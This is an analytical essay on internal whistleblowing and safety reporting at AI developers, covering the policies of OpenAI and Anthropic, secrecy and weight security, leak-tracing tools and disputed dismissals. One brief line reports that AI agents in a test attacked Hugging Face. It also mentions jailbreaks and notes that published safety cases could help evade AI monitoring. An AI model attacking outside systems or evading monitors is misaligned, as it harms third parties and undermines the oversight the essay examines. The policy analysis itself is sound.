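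Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change, but found this next to impossible because everything was moving so fast. He was a senior employee with good access and an obvious interest in safety, and he concluded that he would have more influence from outside. This is one man's judgment, given while explaining why he had quit. But he wrote the company's safety reports, so the company should ask whether its launch schedule leaves enough time for staff to raise objections.

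### Hindsight and the warnings nobody hears about

These cases look clearer now than they did to the people involved. Once we know an event happened, we tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them an outcome. Those people thought the description made that outcome more likely than the others did, even when it was false.

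In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) applied this to negligence. They gave two groups the same evidence about a city's flood risk. They asked one group whether the city should pay for a precaution, and about a quarter said yes. They told the other group that the city had skipped the precaution and a flood had followed, and more than half called the city negligent.

The Tumbler Ridge decision is easy to misjudge in the same way. Suppose OpenAI's reviewers see 1,000 accounts a year that look as alarming as Van Rootselaar's did in June 2025, and one of those users later attacks someone. A manager who never calls the police will be right 999 times, but the public will hear about the one time the manager was wrong. Calling every time would send officers to 999 people who would not have attacked anyone. That could still be the better policy if most visits do little harm and one of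 them might save eight lives. But the attack alone can't show which policy is better, because that also depends on the other 999 accounts. OpenAI could help by publishing how many accounts it considers referring to the police each year and how many it refers.

The company could also test its decision without hindsight. It could mix the file on this account, as it stood in June 2025, with 49 others from the same month and ask outside specialists who don't know the outcomes which ones they would refer. If nine out of ten specialists picked this file, the managers made a poor decision by any standard. If only two did, the families' loss would be just as great, but there would be less reason to think that other managers would have chosen differently. The same method would work for the alert of 27 June, using other alerts from that month.

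Hindsight also affects how we judge the people who gave the warnings. Those who urged calling the police now look wise, and perhaps they were, but we don't know how often they had urged the same about harmless users.

Successful internal warnings rarely become public. If the tester in the earlier example persuades her company to delay its launch and repair the filter, the company has little reason to announce that it nearly released a dangerous model, and her confidentiality agreement probably forbids her from disclosing it.

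The best-documented successful warning comes from outside AI. In 1978 William LeMessurier, the structural engineer of the new 59-storey Citicorp tower in New York, worked out that a strong storm could bring it down. He considered keeping quiet, since the mistake could have ended his career, but he told the architect's lawyers and then the bank. Within weeks, welders were strengthening the joints at night. A newspaper strike helped keep the danger secret, and the public didn't learn how serious it had been until The New Yorker told the story in 1995.

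LeMessurier had several advantages over an employee at an AI developer. He understood the building better than anyone who might have contradicted him, he could take the problem straight to its owner, and the repair was cheap compared with a collapse. Even so, nobody can be sure what his warning prevented, because engineers who recalculated the wind loads decades later found that the tower had probably been in less danger than he believed.

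## Company policies: what developers promise staff who raise concerns

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies on how staff may raise concerns, including whom to tell, and what should happen next. The companies differ most in how they handle a concern about a dangerous model.

### How a report moves through OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) published a policy on 12 January 2026 that separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct means breaking a law or company policy, or endangering people in the workplace. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

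If an employee reports that a colleague has falsified test records, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it passes the report to an investigation team, usually from compliance, employee relations or security. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or policy, then agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". The employee should get an update within 30 days of reporting, unless there are extenuating circumstances.

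In some kinds of cases, OpenAI may contact the employee who raised the concern 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask about retaliation. Its examples are complaints about retaliation, discrimination, harassment and hostile workplaces, so a report of a falsified safety test might not qualify. The check could also come too early, because a manager who resents the report can wait until the next annual review and give the employee a poor rating, which would cost them equity.

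Most of these steps don't apply if the employee's concern is that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's compliance team instead consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are, or it may take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI writes that this process "is not considered a formal investigation". It promises to tell anonymous reporters when the review of a safety concern is over, but it sets deadlines only in the section on misconduct.

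The tester in the earlier example found fourteen dangerous answers nine days before a launch. Even if the 30-day deadline applied to her, the update could arrive three weeks after the model's release. The policy does not require the company to delay a launch while a review is under way.

### Should a safety concern get an investigation?

OpenAI says it uses the lighter process because safety concerns can be "subject to good faith disagreements", as many of them are. Two virologists who read the same fourteen answers may disagree about whether an amateur could use them, and a compliance officer can't settle that by interviewing them. A misconduct investigation would also put one of them under suspicion for holding an opinion. Staff might then keep their doubts to themselves, like the nurses in Edmondson's study who feared blame.

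But other concerns depend on facts that someone can check. For example, the tester's manager either told the executives about the fourteen answers or told them about "some noise". To find out which, the company needs to review documents and hold interviews, which OpenAI promises to do only for misconduct. It could do this without looking for someone to blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes to find their causes and leaves legal liability to the courts. OpenAI could likewise promise that every safety concern that reaches the compliance team will get a short written account of what the decision-makers had seen, and when.

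OpenAI's question about whether the right people had enough information is still a good one. Asking it would reveal that the manager had softened the message, if the reviewers read what the executives received. It would help less in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where senior managers apparently heard the warning and rejected it. The reviewers could find that the right people had made an informed decision and close the case, even if the decision was bad.

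The line between misconduct and a safety concern also depends on intent. OpenAI counts only "intentional violations" of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but lists noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as a safety concern. A case should therefore get an investigation if a launch team knowingly ignored a limit in the framework, and a review if the team misread it. The tester will rarely know which happened, and finding out would take an investigation.

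### What changed after 2024

OpenAI's (2024) first version of the policy, published in October 2024, was only three pages long and set no deadlines. OpenAI referred concerns about launches, research plans and other business decisions to the teams responsible for them, so a complaint about a rushed launch could go to the people rushing it. Under the new policy, the compliance team tracks such concerns and can take them to a board committee, which is probably the biggest improvement for someone like the tester.

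Two other changes are less favourable to staff. The 2024 list of possible concerns included any violation of company policies on AI safety, whether intentional or not. The old policy also forbade staff to try to identify anyone who had used the anonymous line. The main text of the new policy has no such ban, and OpenAI instead assures staff that it can't access the metadata that would identify them. This technical protection is useful, but a manager can still use a report's wording to guess who wrote it.

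The anonymous line itself dates from April 2024, according to a statement that OpenAI (2026) published with the new policy. Vox reported on the company's exit agreements a month later, so OpenAI didn't set up the line in response to that story.

AIWI had sent OpenAI an assessment of the 2024 version with 13 recommendations. It found that the new version significantly or partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. By AIWI's description, however, OpenAI only partly met two of those three, by giving the compliance team a bigger role and by making safety concerns a separate category. AIWI was more positive about the third improvement, the new deadlines, but OpenAI sets these out only for misconduct. OpenAI also told AIWI that it had begun revising the policy before it received the recommendations, so they may not have prompted the eight changes.

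AIWI still found no way for a reporter who disagrees with the outcome to appeal or to go directly to the board's safety committee. The compliance team's independence from the legal department and the executives was unclear. OpenAI's promise to ask for consent before revealing a reporter's identity appears only in the appendix for the European Union. The policy also omits some duties under California law, such as giving the reporter monthly updates, though OpenAI may perform them anyway.

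AIWI also warns that a company policy usually gives employees no legally enforceable rights, especially if they work at will. If no statute protects the tester, she would be relying on OpenAI to follow its own policy.

### Anthropic's policy on breaches of its framework

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it hasn't published. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff could report anonymously through a system run by NAVEX, and reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan. Reports about Kaplan himself went to the company's president. Both are founders and held Anthropic shares worth a fortune.

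AIWI praised Anthropic as the first developer to publish a whistleblowing policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That is a little generous, because a California law requiring large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel was due to take effect within weeks. But the law didn't require Anthropic to publish its policy.

Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 and published the revision on 24 March. It added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This should help employees who are unsure, since they can ask without accusing anyone.

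Under the version of the framework that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic also promises that staff can choose who receives a report. The choices include at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer's conduct, at least one recipient is a director. Anthropic promises to investigate every report promptly and record its findings. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including those that turned out to be wrong. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it tells the board at once and may then tell the public too.

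Anthropic promises an investigation where OpenAI usually promises a review. But Anthropic's promise covers only possible breaches of its framework, which has contained few fixed limits since February 2026. Anthropic now presents its most demanding standards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following them on its own. It does promise either to keep its safeguards as its Risk Reports describe them or to report any noteworthy change.

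If Anthropic weakened a filter against biological weapons and described the change in its next Risk Report, an employee could argue that the company had breached its framework, which asks it to make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. Anthropic could answer that it had made such an attempt. An employee who thought the model too dangerous to release but couldn't name a broken promise would have to raise the concern through ordinary discussion, much as she would at OpenAI.

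Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement terms in exit agreements in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. If it does use a non-disparagement clause, the clause won't stop anyone from revealing that it exists. This would prevent what happened at OpenAI before 2024, when people who had signed such clauses couldn't warn their former colleagues.

### Who may read Anthropic's Risk Reports

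In February 2026 Anthropic promised to show its unredacted Risk Reports to regular-clearance staff. By July it had narrowed this to sharing the final, unredacted reports with at least 200 employees and a "minimally-redacted" version with everyone who has regular clearance. It may redact the staff version for the same reasons as the public one, and its list of reasons is open-ended. It promises to disclose every redaction in the public version and try to give a brief reason, but does not promise this for the staff version.

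Two hundred readers is still a large number, but how much they notice will depend on whether they include virologists, security specialists and people who didn't work on the launch. The framework doesn't explain how Anthropic chooses the 200, or whether other staff can find out who they are. An employee who finds a gap in her copy would want to know whom to ask.

The reports also come late for anyone who wants to change a particular launch. Anthropic publishes them every three to six months, with separate updates for some of its most capable new models. It asks for internal comments on the drafts, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer see those comments before they decide. But Anthropic promises most readers only the final text.

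Employees who object to cuts in the public version of a report could also help bring about an outside review. Anthropic must have at least one outside organisation review the fuller version if the report covers models that could automate AI research and the cuts remove something an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Executives, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the cuts are that serious.

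Outsiders have already done some of this checking. METR had a copy of the February 2026 report that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review and on the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. Under Anthropic's rules, outside reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company. Most of the 200 employees probably hold shares, but they know the systems better than outside reviewers do and don't have to wait for someone to send them a document.

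### What the other developers have published

AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* compares what seven developers have made public and finds that they differ widely in scope, protection from retaliation and the independence of reviews. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, made a similar comparison in late 2025 for its AI Safety Index. The table combines the index's findings with later publications from Anthropic and OpenAI and with Microsoft's general code of conduct, which the index doesn't cover.

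| Company | Public by early 2026 | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its full reporting policy | Figures on how staff use it |
| Anthropic | Its policy on breaches of the safety framework | Its policies on other misconduct |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, with reporting channels and a ban on retaliation | The detailed internal policies |
| Meta | A code of conduct, with channels, a ban on retaliation and a link to a reporting line | The "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that the code mentions |
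| Microsoft | A code of conduct, with channels and a ban on retaliation | Any separate policy for AI safety concerns |
| xAI | A statement that staff are protected if they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety | The policy itself |

In January 2026, AIWI still listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that hadn't published their whistleblowing policies. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have since gone public. Public companies must publish a code of conduct and give staff a confidential way to raise concerns about accounting, but these rules don't require a channel for concerns about dangerous models.

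The Future of Life Institute also sent the companies a questionnaire, and their answers give a rough idea of the unpublished policies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind said their policies cover breaches of the safety framework, safety concerns that break no rule, pressure to suppress concerns, and misleading claims about what a model can do. xAI said its policy covers only violations of laws and regulations, so the tester's fourteen answers might fall outside it. Google DeepMind also reported the strictest timetable: acknowledgement within 7 days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90, with the right to go to the board or a regulator if the company misses a deadline. If its answers are accurate, Google DeepMind's unpublished policy makes some of the best promises in the industry.

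Companies may describe their own policies generously, so their answers need some caution. Google DeepMind replied that its policy was public and pointed to Google's code of conduct, but the institute didn't accept this as a public whistleblowing policy. Asked a question that mentioned both journalists and regulators, OpenAI chose the answer that it broadly protects disclosures to outsiders. But its explanatory note referred only to government agencies, and its 2026 policy lists media leaks as misconduct.

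OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered a question about what happens after retaliation. All except xAI specified disciplinary consequences for people who retaliate. None said that its policy set out specific remedies for the victim, such as compensation or reinstatement. A manager who had the tester dismissed in February might lose his job, but she could still lose the $900,000 in shares she hadn't yet earned. A promise to restore those shares would do more to change her decision than another paragraph forbidding retaliation.

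In the December 2025 edition, the institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI an overall grade of C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. These grades cover the companies' safety work in general, so an employee will learn little from them about whether a reporting channel works.

### The campaign for publication

AIWI launched the Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories, including academics and former employees of AI companies. The campaign argues that staff can't judge a reporting channel they have never heard of, and that outside experts can find weaknesses in a policy only if they can read it. A published policy would also let job applicants compare employers before signing anything.

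AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer for *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one company had responded with a cease-and-desist letter. He wouldn't name the company because he was still trying to work with it. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, didn't answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies.

The companies have offered few reasons for keeping their whistleblowing policies private. The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire asked for reasons, but xAI gave none. The institute reported that Google DeepMind and Meta hadn't explained themselves either. The publication Transformer suggests that executives fear making their companies unmanageable, or giving staff permission to release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing.

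Those fears are a reason to limit what employees may disclose, but not to hide the policy itself. A policy can explain who receives a report and how quickly they must answer without revealing anything about a model. OpenAI wrote in its public January statement that staff may raise concerns but may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects, and gave US national security as the reason.

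Companies have some reasons to keep their whistleblowing policies private. Lawyers have to check an internal policy before the company can publish it, which takes time, and a detailed account of how investigators work could help a guilty employee hide evidence. A company could address both problems by publishing a summary. It may also worry that a dismissed employee will quote its promises back to it, but for employees, being able to do so is one of the main benefits of publication.

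### What nobody can learn from a policy

OpenAI's published policy does not include the number of people who have used it. AIWI calls publishing a policy "Level 1" transparency and publishing data on its use and results "Level 2". For Level 2, it suggests figures such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, how often people who report concerns suffer retaliation, and how satisfied they are with the process. A rising share of anonymous reports, for example, could mean that staff trust their managers less.

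Anthropic already has to collect some data on its internal reporting system for its quarterly board updates, and AIWI noted that the company had informally given METR some information about the system's use. AIWI also credited Anthropic with publicly committing to monitor the system and have it reviewed, though that commitment does not yet include publishing the results.

If a company received six safety reports last year and one led to a dispute over retaliation, publishing numbers that small could reveal to colleagues who was involved. The company could instead combine figures from several years, or give the details only to directors and an outside reviewer. Publishing other figures, such as the median number of days between a report and a decision, carries less risk.

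Even complete figures would not resolve disputes about motive. OpenAI's definition of retaliation covers isolating someone or reducing their responsibilities as well as dismissing them, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management". When the company dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 and they contested it, the definition was not enough to determine who was right. That would require examining how OpenAI had treated other employees in similar circumstances.

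The intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 raise the question of whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it beforehand. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, lists this among the questions that Anthropic hadn't fully answered after an earlier request in August. The company should have a record of any warning an employee submitted through its reporting channel, but it may not know about one she only mentioned to a colleague over lunch.

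### The case for internal audit

Someone who doesn't run the reporting channel could check whether it works. Schuett's proposal for AI developers would give this kind of work to internal auditors who report to the board. They could pick twenty safety concerns that the company had closed and compare what each employee wrote with what the decision-makers received. They could ask those employees what happened next and look at their performance ratings a year later. They could also file a test report and see where it went.

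The reporting line matters because executives have much control over the existing process. At OpenAI, the investigator agrees on the outcome with a manager, and AIWI found no separate route in the policy for reporting misconduct by senior leaders. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer helps decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and can also receive complaints that the company has broken its framework. All four companies that answered the institute's question on independence claimed that their whistleblowing staff can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. An auditor could check whether those staff have ever done so.

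Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, which partly substitutes for an internal auditor, but it limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For example, the reviewer could confirm that the company had investigated a tester's report within a week without checking whether the investigators had understood it. An internal auditor could check that with help from a specialist on another team, such as a virologist.

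The board would need to set its auditors' pay carefully. In an experiment by Balafoutas and colleagues, internal auditors reported less honestly when they shared in a collective reward, and nearly everyone at these companies shares in one. The board could pay the auditors in cash and hire or dismiss their head itself. Paying in cash would make it harder to recruit people who could earn far more in equity elsewhere in the company.

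An audit needn't delay launches, since most of the work is reviewing decisions the company has already made. For the same reason, it wouldn't have helped the tester who had only nine days left, though it might improve the channel for the next person who uses it.

The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, does not. Internal auditors usually check accounts and financial controls, so a board that wants them to follow up on a warning about a model will have to give them that job.

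## Security and confidentiality: what is withheld from staff, and at what cost

Auditors, testers and other staff can check only what the company lets them see, and AI developers have good reasons to keep some things from their own employees. A stolen file can put a dangerous model in the hands of criminals, and a careless message can expose a user's private conversations. But most of these reasons justify hiding only the details. Staff who might help with a problem need to know that it exists and how serious it is, and a company can usually tell them that much safely.

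### Six reasons to keep something from staff

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

| Reason for secrecy | What it covers | What staff can usually still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | The weights, and the passwords and machines that give access to them | Every test result |
| Trade secrets | Training methods, designs and unreleased products | That a method has a safety problem, and how bad it is |
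| Hazardous findings | The wording of a jailbreak, or the steps for growing a virus | That a model exceeds a limit, and by how much |
| Personal data | Users' names and conversations | That some users are doing something dangerous, and how many |
| Legal privilege | Confidential exchanges with lawyers about legal advice | The underlying facts |
| Privacy of people under investigation | Names, accusations and witness statements | Which tests or safeguards they should stop relying on |

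Sometimes a company should hide even the existence of a problem for a while. If it told 4,000 employees about a security flaw in the servers that hold its model weights before fixing it, any employee who wanted to steal the weights would learn about it too. The same goes for a flaw that a model has found in widely used software. But this reason for secrecy no longer applies once someone has fixed the flaw. Google's security researchers usually give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and a developer could set a similar deadline for telling its own staff.

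Companies can easily use legal privilege to withhold more than it protects. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that privilege protects what employees tell the company's lawyers but not the facts they describe. If the tester in the earlier example emails her fourteen dangerous answers to the legal department, her email may be privileged, but the company can still show the test results to its virologist. Lawyers have a reason to limit who reads their advice, since sharing it too widely can end the privilege. A company that sends every bad result to its lawyers first could use that risk as an excuse to tell nobody else.

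Trade secrecy can also hide whether a problem exists. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) criticizes courts that have denied defendants access to the source code of software that produced the evidence against them. If the code contains an error, the defendant can't find it. An AI developer has a weaker case for hiding a fault from its own staff, who have already signed confidentiality agreements, and almost no case for hiding one from its directors, whose job is to oversee the company.

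### Access to weights and access to findings

In June 2024 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that theft of the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (The Star, 2024), a reprint of a New York Times story. Theft is more dangerous now. By August 2026 OpenAI was delaying its Astra model because of what the model could do in cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026).

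The standard work on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for the research organisation RAND in 2024. They identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded states. RAND advised developers to let fewer people access the weights, set up programmes to detect disloyal insiders, and hire outsiders to test their systems by attacking them.

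A company can protect its model's weights without hiding safety findings from staff. A safety tester needs to ask the model questions and record its answers, which she can do without being able to copy the weights. Many protections rely on the size of the weights file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the company limits outgoing data from the servers that hold it to one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy it. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, along with a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights.

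Training methods are harder to protect. RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, points out that an employee can give away a method in a few lines of code or a short conversation, and that a visitor might read it off a screen. Its central principle of protection is therefore compartmentalization, which limits each person to part of the information. The report adds that many frontier developers may already be taking the measures needed at the lower security levels. The higher levels require isolated systems and facilities, closer checks on staff and substantial restrictions on ordinary research.

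People can pass on a safety finding as easily as a training method, so limits on the flow of data won't keep it secret. But most safety findings are much less useful to a thief than a training method. News of the fourteen dangerous answers the tester got would embarrass the company and might lead someone to look for the jailbreak, but a rival would gain little from it.

### Restricted projects

OpenAI's information tenting, which requires staff to have clearance for each project, has apparently made work harder. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that even senior staff were walled off from one another, and that this frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with. Both articles appeared around the same time as the Financial Times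 report of July 2025 and closely resemble it, so they don't count as separate confirmations.

OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to any particular incident, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the effort accelerated after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. But DeepSeek's model can't be the reason tenting began, because OpenAI was already using tenting for o1, released in September 2024.

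None of this shows that tenting hid a safety problem. OpenAI published safety tests when it released o1, so it must have cleared some testers for the project. The danger is that nobody outside the tent knows whether the right testers are inside it, and an employee can't ask about a project she has never heard of. The company could reduce this risk by giving all staff a list of restricted projects by codename, with a cleared contact for safety questions about each one.

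Anthropic's leaders have described a similar but apparently narrower approach. In both Dario Amodei's remarks about a few closely held secrets and the October 2024 clearance plan, the tightest limits apply to the information most useful to rivals. But neither the remarks nor the plan shows how many people Anthropic excludes in practice, or whether they include anyone who should be checking the secret methods for danger.

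Security work can also take time away from testing. In August 2026, members of OpenAI's technical staff told a cybersecurity conference that the company was slowing testing while it upgraded its security practices, Axios reported. The slowdown was probably sensible so soon after agents in a test had attacked Hugging Face. But if a developer slows its tests without slowing its launches, it will know less about each model it releases.

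### Oak Ridge and the diplomatic cables

During the Second World War, the US Army kept the purpose of the uranium secret from most workers at its uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The physicist Richard Feynman described the result in his lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. His colleague Emilio Segrè visited the plant and saw workers moving a tank of uranium solution. Segrè asked whether they would handle the solution the same way after purifying it, and the workers saw no reason not to.

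The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and planned never to keep that much in one place. No one had told them that water slows neutrons, which lets a much smaller amount in solution start a chain reaction. It wouldn't have exploded like a bomb, but the radiation could have killed the people nearby. The physicists who understood the danger had never seen the plant's procedures.

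Feynman went to Oak Ridge and explained how neutrons behave, and the engineers were able to change their plans without learning how to design a bomb. He told the story thirty years later and enjoyed telling it, so some details may be too neat. But compartmentalization makes this kind of mistake likely, because each group had only half of the information it needed to see the danger.

Wide access has also led to leaks. After the attacks of September 2001, critics blamed American agencies for failing to share information, and the State Department put many of its diplomatic cables on a classified network that the military could also use. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports and gave them to WikiLeaks. Some people regard her as a whistleblower, and the files contained evidence of civilian deaths,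 but most of the cables had nothing to do with any wrongdoing she had found. The State Department then cut the military network off from its cable database.

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, may have needed to read cables about Iraq, but she didn't need to copy a quarter of a million cables from embassies around the world, and nobody stopped her. An alarm triggered when anyone copied more than 500 in a day could have prevented most of the leak without denying analysts any cable they needed. An AI developer could likewise let hundreds of people read its safety findings on screen, one report at a time, while allowing very few to download the archive.

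### Tracing leaks

In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI was using a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to hunt down internal leakers*, the security team gives the tool a news article, and the tool searches internal documents, Slack messages and emails for the same information. It then suggests where the leak came from and lists who had access. The report relies on one unnamed source, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

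OpenAI runs on Slack, so such a tool would cover much of its employees' working life. It would also weaken the protection a large group gives an anonymous source, because a news story usually contains several facts. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees and a story contains three facts, one visible to 200 of them, another to 100 and the third to 40. If those groups were unrelated, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance that anyone except the source could see all three. Real groups overlap, because the same team works with all three facts, so the tool might produce a dozen names, which is still few enough to question one by one.

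The tool could easily identify the wrong person, because the source may have heard one of the facts over lunch. A company that acts on the list without further evidence will eventually accuse someone innocent.

Developers are entitled to look for people who sell their secrets or hand them to a rival. A search tool that starts from a newspaper article shouldn't affect someone who reports confidentially to a regulator, but the security team could just as easily paste in a complaint from the company's anonymous line. OpenAI could restore its 2024 ban on trying to identify people who use that line, and record every search so that someone outside the security team can check it. Otherwise a cautious employee has to assume that anything she writes on a company system could be used to identify her.

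### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In a June 2024 podcast interview, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had been a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, said he had written a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign thieves from stealing its weights or its most important methods. He said he showed it to some colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly found it helpful. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises the interview.

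A few weeks later there was a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of directors. The directors pressed the managers about security, and human resources gave him a formal warning. According to Futurism, he said it had called the memo "racist" and "unconstructive" because the memo warned about the Chinese Communist Party.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*). He said this was normal at OpenAI then, and that he had removed anything sensitive. The company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028, a timetable he thought it had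 already made public. He also said the company told him he would have received only a warning if he hadn't sent his security memo.

OpenAI denies this. According to The Star, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that they "did not lead to his separation". She also said the company disagreed with many of the claims he had made since.

The two sides also disagree about the security incident. The New York Times connected the memo with the theft from OpenAI's staff forum in early 2023. According to CryptoSlate, OpenAI replied that it had dealt with that breach and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. But Aschenbrenner described an incident that took place after he wrote the memo. Either he meant a later incident that OpenAI hasn't described in public, or someone has the order of events wrong.

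OpenAI dismissed a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking at the same time. The Information, which first reported the dismissals, couldn't establish what either man had leaked. If Izmailov had never complained to the board, his dismissal would support OpenAI's version a little, since it would show that the company dismissed people for leaking alone. The treatment of other employees who sent drafts to outside researchers would be better evidence. If ten of them kept their jobs, the memo probably contributed to the first researcher's dismissal. Only OpenAI has the records to check this.

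The warning is harder to defend than the dismissal, if he describes it correctly. A company should keep a memo about weak security from the public, but he gave it to directors, who were entitled to read it. The dismissal raises the separate question of what counted as confidential. If one line about a date can make sharing an ordinary draft a leak, staff can't know in advance what they may share. OpenAI could have avoided much of this dispute by having someone approve and label documents before they went to outsiders.

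### Would secret development be more dangerous?

Aschenbrenner wanted OpenAI to guard its methods more closely, but Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee who refused to sign its exit agreement, worries about too much secrecy. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he predicts that a company that builds AGI will try to keep it secret for months while using it to develop even more capable systems. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for working out whether these systems were safe, and an equally small group would read their reports and decide which concerns to dismiss.

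He expects the company's leaders to fear public anger, faster competition and a government shutdown. They might tell the White House about the secret project to protect themselves. A president who had already agreed to the project would be inclined to see any whistleblower as a traitor, so whistleblowers would lose their most important external reporting route before anyone tried to use it.

In his essay for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he runs, he says companies should tell the public what their best internal systems can do and publish safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough. Employees could criticise these in public without asking permission. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model a company uses internally, but he doesn't propose publishing the weights. He estimates that these measures would put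 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for problems.

Spies and rivals would be looking too. With the earlier model's 0.1 per cent chance of a leak per person, at least one of ten thousand people would be practically certain to leak, so a company should give them only what it could tolerate seeing published. Access to a model can help a competitor even without the weights. OpenAI believes that DeepSeek trained its model partly on ChatGPT's answers, though Maginative notes that DeepSeek had not responded to the allegation. Monitoring can catch someone who asks for millions of answers, but it can't stop a rival from learning what is possible.

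Kokotajlo says he isn't confident in his proposals and accepts that they would let some bad actors find things out sooner. He used to think that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China's government will find out what is happening anyway. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from most of Congress but not from Stalin.

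This comparison works well for states with good spies. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, worked in the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where he would have known much of the design under almost any system of compartments. The comparison works less well for a criminal group or a smaller company, which may know only what a developer publishes. DeepSeek released a reasoning model about four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much OpenAI's announcement helped, but it did confirm that the approach worked.

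Kokotajlo's argument is strongest for safety cases. An explanation of why a company trusts its monitoring system rarely helps anyone build a model. It might help someone evade the monitoring, so the company would need to leave out some details. His argument is weakest for early announcements of a new capability, because rivals can learn from them where to put their effort. A company could tell its staff, a regulator and a few outside specialists about the capability, and announce it publicly later.

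### Redacted summaries and cleared reviewers

A good redacted summary removes details an attacker could use but keeps enough information for employees to tell whether the company has broken its own rule, and to object if it has. For the tester's result, it might read: "With a jailbreak, the model gave useful answers to 14 of 40 questions about growing a dangerous virus. Our limit is two." This omits the virus's name and the jailbreak method but includes the result and the limit. A vaguer summary, such as "Testers found some biology issues, which the team is addressing", would omit the fact that the model exceeded the limit.

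The person who writes the summary may want the launch to go ahead, so someone else should compare the summary with the original. Anthropic makes this comparison possible by giving at least 200 employees the full Risk Reports, while other staff get a version with small cuts. The check would work better if those employees had to confirm in writing that the cut version omitted nothing important, because otherwise each of them can assume that another reader has checked.

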